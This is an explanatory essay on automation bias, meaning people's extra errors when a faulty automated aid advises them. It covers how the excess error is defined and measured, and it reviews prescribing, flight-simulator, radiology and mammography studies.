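# Automation bias: why people make more errors with a faulty automated adviser than on their own

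## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated adviser's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It does little harm while the adviser is right, but when the adviser is wrong, people who rely on it make mistakes that some of them would have avoided alone. Psychologists first described the effect among users of cockpit automation, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, hiring and chatbot use.

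Suppose a pharmacist uses software that checks each prescription against the patient's record and shows an alert when it finds a danger. One prescription is for a safe drug, but an alert appears because the software has matched the drug against a medicine the patient stopped taking a year ago. The record, one click away, shows the date, but the pharmacist refuses to dispense the drug without opening the record. Another patient's prescription is for a drug that clashes with a current medicine, and the software gives no alert. The pharmacist would have found the clash by reading the patient's list of medicines, but hands the drug over without checking it.

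An aid is any automated adviser whose output a person may follow or reject, from a cockpit monitor to a chatbot. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong recommendation although better evidence was available, such as refusing a safe drug because the aid warned against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as handing over a dangerous drug when the aid gave no warning. Lyell and colleagues, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), tested medical students for both errors, counting missed prescribing errors as omissions and accepted false alerts as commissions.

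The two terms come from aviation. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA from the 1990s, describes four years of work on the problem with Kathleen Mosier of the agency's Ames Research Center. Investigators had traced many accidents to human error, and the industry had responded by automating more of the flying, including navigation and fault detection. Skitka and Mosier suspected that aids meant to remove human error would also create new opportunities for it.

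Their 1998 paper on pilots defines automation bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats the paper as the classic statement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a slightly different wording from Mosier and co-authors, in which the bias is the tendency to take the shortcut and the errors are its result. This second definition better fits the pharmacist, who may leave the record unopened every day but make an error only when the software fails.

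Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a mistake made with an aid counts as automation bias only if evidence against the aid's output was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised it with proper effort. If the only note about the stopped medicine had been in another hospital's files, the pharmacist's refusal would still have been a mistake, but not a case of automation bias. The same is true if the workload left no reasonable time to look.

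A commission error can happen in two ways. A person may follow the aid without checking the evidence, or may check, see that the evidence contradicts the aid, and follow the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The distinction matters for any remedy, since making the record easier to open would help only the pharmacist who had not opened it.

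### Complacency, trust and overreliance

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires, usually while busy with other tasks. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot's altitude because the radio needs attention is complacent. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single account based on attention. The two overlap because a person who commits an omission error has often simply stopped looking. But automation bias can occur without a competing task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reviews that found it in people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace with a computer's reading beside it.

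Automation bias shows in what people do, so a questionnaire about trust, which is an attitude, is a poor substitute for counting errors. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define trust as a belief in a system's competence and reliability, and reliance as the observable decision to follow or override its recommendation. A user may trust an aid and still overrule it on a hard case, or rely on an aid despite doubting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour well but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk.

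Overreliance is the broadest of these terms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define it as relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting a wrong output or by delegating something one should have done oneself. The term describes a behaviour, whatever its cause. The causes they list include an interface with no friction and an organisation that treats the system as an authority. They consider automation bias one of several mechanisms that produce overreliance. The opposite failure is underreliance, which includes algorithm aversion, the rejection of an aid's advice when it is right.

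### Excess error

Some pharmacists would refuse the safe drug, or miss the dangerous one, with no software in the room. To show that an aid makes people do worse, a researcher has to subtract those errors. The result is the excess error:

E = P(error | aid wrong) − P(error | no aid)

P(error | aid wrong) is the share of people who err on a case when the aid is wrong about it. P(error | no aid), the unaided baseline, is the share of comparable people who err on the same case without an aid. For example, 100 pharmacists without software review a prescription that looks risky but is safe, and 40 refuse it. Of another 100 who see a false alert, 60 refuse it. The excess error, P(error | aid wrong) − P(error | no aid), is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.

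The definition requires comparable people and the same case because differences in either can distort the measurement. If the more cautious pharmacists use the software, E will partly reflect their caution, so experimenters assign people to conditions at random. The cases must match because aids may well fail on the harder ones, where unaided people also make more errors. A baseline taken from ordinary cases would then be too low, which would make the excess error too high.

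Skitka's experiment on omission errors met the condition that people with and without an aid face the same cases. Eighty students flew a simplified simulated aircraft, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and half without one. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On those six, both groups had the same information from their gauges and map. If the aided students missed more of the six, the cause had to be having had the aid the rest of the time, not general inattention.

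Skitka reported no baseline for commission errors because, she argued, they are logically possible only with an aid. That is correct under her definition, since an unaided person has no directive to follow. But a person can commit the same wrong act without an aid. For example, a pharmacist can refuse to dispense a safe drug without being prompted. If the experimenter counts refusals rather than obedience to the aid, there is a baseline, and the formula works for both kinds of error. Where an unaided person would almost never commit the act, the baseline is close to zero and omitting it makes little difference.

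E has two limits. It cannot exceed 100 points minus the baseline, so on a case that 70% of people get wrong without the aid, a faulty aid can add at most 30 points. E also counts errors without showing how they came about. The pharmacist who never opened the record and the one who read it but deferred to the aid contribute equally to E. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record what each one looked at before deciding.

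### Three comparisons

Studies of automation bias compare people's answers with a wrong aid and with no aid, with a wrong aid and with a correct aid, or before and after advice. Not all of them calculate E.

Comparing people's errors when the aid is wrong with their errors when they have no aid is the most direct test of whether they do worse than they would alone. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is a good example. Its 120 students prescribed for nine clinical scenarios, with decision support that was correct, incorrect or absent. The scenarios without support provide the baseline, and those with correct support show how much the aid helps when it works.

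**Wrong aid against correct aid.** Here everyone has an aid, and the researcher compares the cases on which it was wrong with those on which it was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Because the same readers meet both sorts of suggestion, differences between readers cannot explain the result. The trouble is that the gap has two parts:

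P(error | aid wrong) − P(error | aid correct) = E + [P(error | no aid) − P(error | aid correct)]

The part in square brackets is the help that a correct aid gives. Suppose only 10 of 100 pharmacists refuse the risky-looking prescription when the software correctly marks it as safe. The gap between wrong and correct aid is then 60 − 10 = 50 points, of which 20 are excess error and 30 are help. Now suppose the false alert had no effect, so 40 pharmacists refused the drug with or without it. The gap would still be 30 points. A large gap shows that people respond to the aid, but it can occur even if the aid never makes anyone worse. If the wrong and correct outputs are given on different cases, any difference in difficulty between those cases also affects the gap.

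**Before against after.** In this design a person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again, so that each person supplies their own baseline. Campagner and colleagues sort the results by whether the first answer, the aid and the final answer were right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Four of them have a wrong aid. With 100 pharmacists and the same false alert, they might look like this:

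| Answer before the alert | Answer after the false alert | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 |

Before the alert 40 were wrong, and afterwards 60 were. The rise of 20 points equals the 25 who changed from a right answer to a wrong one minus the 5 who changed from wrong to right. The medical literature calls these changes negative and positive consultations, respectively. A study that reports only negative consultations would put the damage here at 25 points instead of 20.

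This comparison can show that people do worse than they would alone, but it may understate the effect in a pharmacy where the alert appears first. People may cling to an answer they have already given, and after working through the case they know more about it than someone who sees the alert straight away. They also look at the case twice, and Gadala (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias*, lists this "second look" among the factors an experimenter has to take into account. A control group that answers twice with no advice in between would show how many answers change on their own. The design also does not suit monitoring tasks well, because each event happens only once and nobody has a first answer to record.

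In any of these designs, averaging over all cases can hide automation bias. Suppose an aid is right on 90 cases out of 100 and wrong on 10. Without it, a pharmacist gets 18 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 wrong. With it, the pharmacist gets 9 of the 90 and 6 of the 10 wrong. Total errors fall from 20 to 15, which is a real improvement, but the error rate on the ten cases where the aid was wrong rises from 20% to 60%. Gadala found this kind of masking in several medical studies, where gains from good advice offset losses from bad advice. The choice of denominator can also make the effect look small. If bad advice turns four right answers wrong, that is 4% of all 100 consultations but 40% of the 10 in which the aid was wrong.

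### Follow rates, points and ratios

Many experiments report a follow rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people adopt. In the table it is 60%, since 60 pharmacists finally refused the drug, as the false alert implied they should. But 35 of them had decided to refuse it before any alert appeared. Campagner and colleagues raise this objection to measures based on agreement between person and machine, because without the person's own prior judgment, nobody can tell whether the machine influenced the person or the two happened to agree. As a measure of harm, the follow rate would overstate the excess error of 20 points by a factor of three.

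The follow rate is close to the excess error when hardly anyone would have reached the faulty recommendation alone. It exceeds the excess error by more when the recommendation is a mistake that many people would have made anyway. Some researchers count only people who started out right. In the table, 25 of those 60 people, or 42%, switched to the wrong answer after a false alert. This percentage measures how often a false alert overturns a correct judgment, but it is also higher than the excess error because it leaves out everyone who was already wrong.

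The same change can also be reported in different units. A rise in errors from 40% to 60% is a rise of 20 percentage points, or of 50 percent, because 60 is one and a half times 40. Medical papers often use odds, the number of people who err divided by the number who do not. Here the odds rise from 40/60 to 60/40, an odds ratio of 2.25. Campagner and colleagues invert the odds ratio, so that values below one mean harm, and would report this result as 0.44.

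All four figures are correct, but only the 20-point difference shows how many extra people out of a hundred made the mistake. Relative figures look most dramatic when errors are rare. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the error rate but adds only two errors per hundred cases, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a relative increase of just 50 percent but adds twenty. If a paper reports "50 percent more errors" without the baseline, readers can't work out the excess error.

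## How large the extra error is

An error rate described as "30 to 60 percent higher" with a faulty aid could be higher in relative terms or in percentage points. If people make errors 10% of the time without the aid, a relative increase would raise the rate to between 13% and 16%, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to between 40% and 70%.

Readers can calculate both figures from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, because the study had 120 medical students prescribe with correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts.

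### Prescribing with correct, incorrect and no alerts

The students were in the last two years of a medical degree at Australian universities. Each worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case included a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist judged the danger potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three. The students could look up any drug in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference available inside the system, so they always had a way to catch a wrong alert.

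In three cases, the software warned only about the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. In the last three, it did no checking, and the researchers told the students this and advised them to use the handbook. Cases were assigned to these three conditions at random.

The researchers also told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" but had occasionally been wrong, that they should always double-check with the handbook, and that they should rely on the handbook if the two disagreed. This description flattered the software, which was wrong in half of the cases in which it ran. Even so, a student who followed the instruction would have caught both the false warnings and the missing ones. Most did not:

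| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The excess error is the last column minus the first, and the ratio is the last column divided by the first:

Omission: 77.8 − 49.1 = 28.7 points; 77.8 / 49.1 ≈ 1.6

Commission: 64.3 − 7.4 = 56.9 points; 64.3 / 7.4 ≈ 8.7

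In percentage points, the two results round to 30 and 60. As relative increases they are just under 60 percent and about 770 percent.

The paper describes the percentage-point differences as "28.7% more" missed errors and "56.9% more" commission errors, which most readers would take to be relative increases. The same results section also reports that incorrect alerts raised the total number of prescribing errors by 86.6%, from 320 to 597, which is a relative increase. That total includes errors unrelated to the alerts, mostly transcription errors. The 86.6% figure also compares raw counts from unequal numbers of cases, so the rise per case is somewhat smaller.

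The excess error was twice as large for withheld drugs as for missed dangers, largely because the baselines differed. About half of the students missed the dangerous drug without any software, so faulty software could add at most 50.9 percentage points. It added 28.7, or 56% of the possible increase. Only about 7% withheld the safe drug without software, so the false alert could add up to 92.6 points. It added 56.9, or 61%. Measured as a share of the possible increase, the missing alert and the false alert had similar effects. However, the experiment cannot fully separate these effects because both failures occurred in the same case. A student busy with a false warning about one drug may have looked less carefully at the others.

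Measured against the condition without alerts, incorrect alerts did more harm for withheld drugs (56.9 points) than for missed dangers (28.7 points). Comparing incorrect alerts only with correct ones would reverse this ranking, with gaps of 59.0 points for withheld drugs and 69.5 for missed dangers. Those gaps also include the help that correct alerts gave, which was 2.1 points for withheld drugs and 40.8 for missed dangers.

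When the baseline error rate is this low, a small change in it can change the ratio greatly. In the simplest cases, 4 of 120 students withheld the safe drug without alerts, and 83 did so after a false alert, a ratio of about 21. In the complex cases, the numbers were 15 and 77, a ratio of about 5. The ratio fell by three-quarters, mainly because eleven more students made the error unaided. The difference between the two error rates changed much less, from 65.8 to 51.7 percentage points.

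The researchers had expected complexity and interruptions to make automation bias worse, but neither made a detectable difference. Simple cases contained six pieces of information and three medicines, while complex cases contained seventeen pieces of information and eight medicines. With incorrect alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 79.2% of simple cases and 75.0% of complex ones. They missed it in 79.3% of a third set of cases, in which the system interrupted them while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

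These null results are weak evidence that workload is harmless. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 45.8% of simple cases and 48.3% of complex ones, so the extra information barely made the danger harder to find. After an interruption, students could easily pick up where they had stopped because their half-finished orders were still on the screen, a reminder that clinicians on a busy ward may not have.

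The figures also don't measure the error rate in hospitals, as the researchers acknowledge. No patient could come to harm in the experiment, and more than half of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. The experiment shows how far wrong alerts can mislead people who have some training, a reference to consult and an explicit warning.

### The pooled estimate from earlier medical studies

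Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports a much smaller figure. Its systematic review, also published as a journal article, started from 13,821 papers and kept 74, from healthcare, aviation and other fields. Only four were good enough and similar enough to pool. In those four, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26 percent compared with no advice (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

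In Goddard's raw counts, people given wrong advice made 231 errors in 427 decisions (54.1%), while people without advice made 172 in 407 (42.3%). The difference is just under 12 percentage points. Across the four studies, it ranged from about 8 points to about 17.

In three of the four studies, participants read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses checked drug infusions against either computer-generated or handwritten orders. This study fits the question less well because it compared two kinds of order rather than having an adviser with having none.

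For one of the heart-trace studies, Goddard describes groups of 56 and 49 but enters exactly twice as many decisions, 112 and 98, into the calculation, perhaps because each reading supplied two outcomes. If so, the calculation treats linked decisions as independent. This has little effect on the pooled ratio because the study carries less than a tenth of the weight. Without it, the ratio would be about 1.23.

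Goddard's 26% is a relative increase and the prescribing experiment's 28.7% is a difference in percentage points, so the two similar figures can't be compared directly. In the same units, Goddard's pooled studies show 12 extra errors per hundred decisions, and the prescribing experiment shows 29 extra missed dangers and 57 extra withheld drugs per hundred.

Part of the gap again comes from the baseline, because a ratio cannot rise far where people already make many errors. In the heart-trace study with the most weight, 70% of unaided readers made the error, so even if every reader with wrong advice had made it, the ratio would have been only 1.43. This explains why the pooled ratio is so far below the 8.7 for withheld drugs, but not the difference for missed dangers, where the students' baseline of 49% was close to the pooled 42%.

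The software was different too. The pooled studies used written advice that the reader could ignore, while the prescribing system stopped the student with a warning and required them to remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the warning. That could explain some of the withheld drugs, but it can't directly explain the missed dangers, because no warning appeared in those cases. The pooled participants were also mostly practising doctors and nurses, not students. With only four studies to compare against one, nobody can say how much each difference matters.

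Goddard also reports negative consultations, in which users changed a right answer to a wrong one. In four studies, these made up 6% to 11% of all cases, including those in which the advice was right. Goddard considered them the clearest sign of automation bias but left the four studies out of the pooled estimate because they had no control group.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recently measured the same kind of figure in pathology. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside the image. The experts' overall accuracy improved with the AI, and negative consultations came to about 7%, which the researchers describe as in line with the earlier range. This figure does not show that wrong advice adds only seven percentage points of error, because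 it is not a share of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

### What newer reviews add

Reviewers have had few comparable results to pool. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that studies differed widely in how they reported automation bias, and that few tested it statistically against a control condition. More recent reviews cover far more participants but do not establish how large the extra error is. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants, and its research questions concern causes, related biases, explanations, knowledge of AI and individual differences.

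Some reviews count how many studies found the effect. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no such evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found descriptions of over-reliance, confirmation bias or automation bias in 10 of 57 studies. These counts don't show how large the effect is, and studies that don't mention it may not have tested for it.

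*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, combined five studies into an odds ratio of 4.89, with a wide confidence interval of 2.14 to 11.18. This is the pooled figure that comes closest to the range of 30 to 60 points. If radiologists would otherwise err on 20% of images, it means that they err on 55%, a rise of 35 points. The confidence interval corresponds to a rise of 15 to 54 points.

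But probably not all of this is excess error. The poster's most striking result is that inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the same figures for the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong ratings, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the starting level of roughly 80% as accuracy "under correct advice". So at least one of the five studies seems to have compared wrong advice with correct advice, and the pooled odds ratio mixes the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice.

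The broadest comparison with unaided people points to a much smaller effect. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which 1,229 people made about 41,000 judgments, on subjects including skin lesions, deepfake videos, news headlines and the likelihood of rearrest. Their main interest was a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks ties. When the AI was wrong, this procedure was 11.89 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people alone. Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of wrong advice:

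17.19 − 11.89 = 5.3 points

When the AI was right, the same subtraction gives a gain of about 5.5 points. So people in these datasets did not respond strongly to the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The loss was small partly because people in about half of the datasets judged each case alone before they saw the advice. Berger and colleagues estimate that people who had answered correctly kept their answer 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice. The AI's mistakes also tended to fall on cases that people found hard. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, an independent second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with the AI slightly more than half the time. Many people would have been wrong on those cases anyway, so the wrong advice could cause fewer extra errors.

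The figure of 5.3 points may understate the effect of plainly wrong advice, because Berger and colleagues also counted some inconclusive advice as wrong. In the headlines dataset, a language model answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines, and they counted those answers as wrong. They did the same with undefined results in the two colonoscopy datasets. Inconclusive advice is less likely to lead people to a particular wrong answer.

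### Where 30 to 60 points fits

Individual experiments range more widely than the pooled figures. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then three times with AI results that the researchers had made up, twelve of which were wrong. When the supposed AI labelled a cancer normal, the share of readings that missed it rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%. When it labelled a healthy chest abnormal, the rate of unnecessary follow-ups rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

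The excess error at the top of both ranges is similar, at 30 and 35 percentage points, but the ratios are about 12 and 1.7. The analysis included only five radiologists, and the missed cancers came from four images, so the low baseline and the ratio of 12 that depends on it are very uncertain.

The range within each result reflects how the researchers presented the AI. The radiologists' miss rate was highest, at 33.0%, when they believed the AI's result would stay on file and the display did not mark the suspicious area. Adding a box around that area on images the AI called abnormal cut the rate to 20.7%. This fits the assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the size of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

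Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older mammography study by Alberdi and co-authors. In that study, 46% of readers without a detection aid recognised cancers that the aid had missed, compared with 21% of readers who used the aid. That is 25 extra misses per hundred, close to the students' 28.7.

The extra error was similar in the simplest task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by whether they had more dark or light cells. The simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one mixture, 60% dark and 40% light. In the first phase, participants with the AI misclassified 32% to 35% of those images, compared with 4% for participants without it. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, which suggests that some people followed the AI nearly every time while others ignored it.

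Some studies found smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's answers about X-ray images before and after advice. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films. In one of their experiments, correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when people could consult a language model that was nearly always wrong. The drop could not have exceeded 28 points, because so few people knew the answers without the model.

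No pooled estimate of excess error lies between 30 and 60 points. Goddard's figure is about 12 points, and Berger and colleagues' is about 5. The radiology odds ratio converts to a figure in the 30-to-60-point range only if one assumes a baseline and uses a comparison that partly counts the help from correct advice.

The most likely source of the range is the prescribing experiment, whose two results round to its end points. The range could also come from the mammography experiment, where accuracy was 37 to 60 points lower with wrong ratings than with correct ones. A third figure, often found near the top of the range, is the 65% error rate on false cockpit prompts in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). It has no unaided error rate to compare with, so the extra error can't be calculated.

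So the extra error was roughly 30 to 60 points in some experiments where researchers planted errors that people could usually have caught, but that range is a poor estimate of the effect of an average wrong recommendation. In the table, "wrong / none" means a comparison between a wrong aid and no aid, and a dash means the published figures do not allow the calculation.

| Study | Comparison | Extra errors, in points | Ratio |
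|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | Wrong / none | 28.7 omission; 56.9 commission | 1.6; 8.7 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | Wrong / none | 18–30 missed cancers; 29–35 false alarms | 8–12; 1.6–1.7 |
| Alberdi and co-authors, mammograms | Wrong / none | 25 | 1.5 |
| *Warning people about the risk of AI error* | Wrong / none | 28–31 | 8–9 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, film questions | Wrong / none | 18, counting "I don't know" as an error | 1.3 |
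| Goddard, four studies pooled | Wrong / none | 12 | 1.26 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets pooled | Wrong / none | 5.3 | – |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Before / after | 4.8 overall; 9.6 students | – |
| Mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Wrong / correct | 37–60, including help from correct advice | 3–4 |
| *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology*, five studies pooled | Partly wrong / correct | – | Odds ratio 4.89 |

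## When the aid stays silent: missed problems

An aid that reports problems does part of the work of noticing them. As long as it reports nearly everything, the person using it gains little by also watching the instruments, so they turn their attention to other work. When the aid then fails to report a problem, nobody is looking at the instruments that show it.

The simulator experiment in Skitka's NASA report is a direct test of whether this happens.

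### Six unannounced events

Each of the 80 students watched a screen divided into four parts. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for their aircraft. This task never stopped and needed the most constant attention. In the second, a square moved across a map, and they had to press a button each time it passed a marked point. The third showed four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the matching button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. In the fourth, the aid announced events and recommended responses, but only half of the students had it.

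The eight trials lasted just over eight minutes each and contained 100 events, or about one every 40 seconds. The aid failed to announce six: two points on the map, two single gauges and two sets of three gauges. A student who kept watching the map and gauges would have caught a missed event only about once every eleven minutes. An occasional glance was not enough to catch a gauge problem, because the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds whether or not the student had responded.

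Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while students without it missed 0.18:

With the aid: 2.44 / 6 = 40.7%

Without the aid: 0.18 / 6 = 3.0%

Excess error: 40.7 − 3.0 = 37.7 points

Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed no button, since even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. The difference is therefore in how often students noticed events, rather than how often they chose the right response. The events were also easy to notice, as the 3% baseline shows, so a faulty aid could do far more harm than in the prescribing experiment.

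The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in a journal as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Aviation Today's summary of that paper gives miss rates of 41% and 3%, which match the averages. The 65% is probably a mistake. It is also the rate at which the same students followed the aid's wrong directives (3.92 out of six).

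### What the students believed about the aid

The students stopped watching even though, judging by their answers to a questionnaire after the trials, they underestimated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce. All 40 students with the aid remembered that the gauges and map were always accurate. Only three said the aid was completely reliable, and even they gave estimates above zero when asked how often it had failed.

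So an inflated belief in the aid's reliability can't explain the average result. Differences in belief might still explain why some students missed more events than others. Skitka correlated the students' answers with the number of unannounced events they missed:

| Student's answer | Correlation with missed events |
|---|---|
| Stronger belief that the aid made responses more accurate | 0.44 |
| Stronger agreement that the aid let the student off-load responsibility | 0.44 |
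| Higher estimate of how many events the aid missed | −0.32 |
| Higher estimate of how often the aid gave a wrong directive | −0.35 |

The last two correlations are negative, so students who reported more failures by the aid missed fewer events, and students who thought it more reliable missed more. The report's summary of these figures contains the opposite claim, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The report marks the −0.35 as statistically significant but not the −0.32.

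Even read correctly, these two correlations are poor evidence that the students' beliefs affected how closely they watched the gauges. Students could report only the failures they had noticed. Those who watched the gauges closely would have caught more of the unannounced events, and so had more failures to report. The correlation would be negative even if the students' beliefs had no effect.

The link with responsibility fits an explanation that Aviation Today's article takes from research on groups. People tend to make less effort when they share a task (social loafing), and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. But the students again answered after the trials, so those who had stopped watching the gauges might have agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility simply because that described what they had done. A correlation of 0.44 also leaves about four-fifths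 of the variation in missed events unexplained.

### Attention and competing tasks

In the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. This explanation does not require any mistaken belief. A pilot who is steering by hand has to look away from the steering to check a gauge, and the check is easy to skip if an aid is already monitoring the gauge. Complacency affected both beginners and experts, and practice alone did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes, along with the characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation.

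Competing tasks matter to this account because checking the aid takes attention away from them. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, cite an argument by Wickens and Dixon that people under a high workload knowingly depend on imperfect aids to save mental resources for other tasks. Skitka's students could have thought the aid missed one event in five and still decided that the joystick needed their attention more.

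Skitka found no significant difference in steering between the students with the aid and those without it. This fits the explanation badly, because students who had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick should have steered better. The two groups also rated the session as equally difficult and reported equal effort. Any extra attention may have been too small to improve the steering, or it may have gone elsewhere. The students with the aid noticed less, but the experiment did not record where they looked, so we don't know where their attention went.

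In another of Skitka's experiments, having a second person did not significantly reduce the number of missed events. In this experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, all with an aid that again failed to announce six events. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events, or 31%.

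If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs clearly did not watch independently. Both members had other work and could expect the aid to announce most events, so they probably neglected the gauges at the same moments. Each may also have left the watching to the other. This experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't show how many events a pair would have missed without one.

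### Missed cancers in mammography

Competing tasks do not fully explain omission errors, because automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. Lyell and Coiera found that in these cases people are usually making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a system, and the aid's output is hard to check.

Reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, is such a task. The reader examines a woman's images and decides whether to recall her for further tests. In the early 2000s, British researchers ran a trial of ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on scanned films. Readers were supposed to study the films as usual before looking at the marks, which were meant only to draw attention to areas they might have overlooked. Fifty readers went through 180 cases twice, once with the program and once without. On average, the program did not significantly change the share of women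 with cancer or the share of healthy women that readers recalled.

The trial gave little evidence about what happens when the program misses a cancer, because the program had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the trial. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of those. Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the program's marks and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% for readers using the program in the trial.

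The new cancers might simply have been harder to see. To find out, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers without the program, who recalled 68% of the cancers. This table shows the share of cases that each group recalled:

| Cases | Number | Recalled without the program | Recalled with the program | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% | 25 |
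| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% | 9 |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 12 | 13% | 8% | 5 |

The often-quoted figures of 46% and 21% apply only to the nine cancers on which the program placed no marks. For all 20 cancers it missed, the rates were about 57% without the program and 39% with it.

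Alberdi and colleagues asked six senior readers to look at these cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and then judged that six of the 30 were probably undetectable on the films. With those six removed, readers without the program recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers and readers with it recalled 33%, which is still a large gap.

A more serious weakness is that the two groups contained different people, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. They ran the second experiment only because the result of the first had surprised them. The group without the program found more cancers even though only six of its 19 readers were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 readers who had the program.

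Readers without the program recalled more cases of every kind, including healthy women and correctly marked cancers, where a missing mark could not have misled anyone. Their odds of recalling a correctly marked cancer were 90/10, or 9.0, compared with 81/19, or 4.3, for readers with the program. Their odds were also about twice as high for unmarked healthy cases. If they were simply twice as inclined to recall anyone, adjusting for this by halving their odds for the nine unmarked cancers would lower their recall rate from 46% to about 30%, still above the 21% for readers with the program.

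On that assumption, about 16 of the 25 points could come from a general difference in willingness to recall, and only 9 from the missing marks. The program could have caused that general difference by making its users less willing to recall anyone. But this experiment can't show whether it did, because the readers with the program might have been more reluctant from the start.

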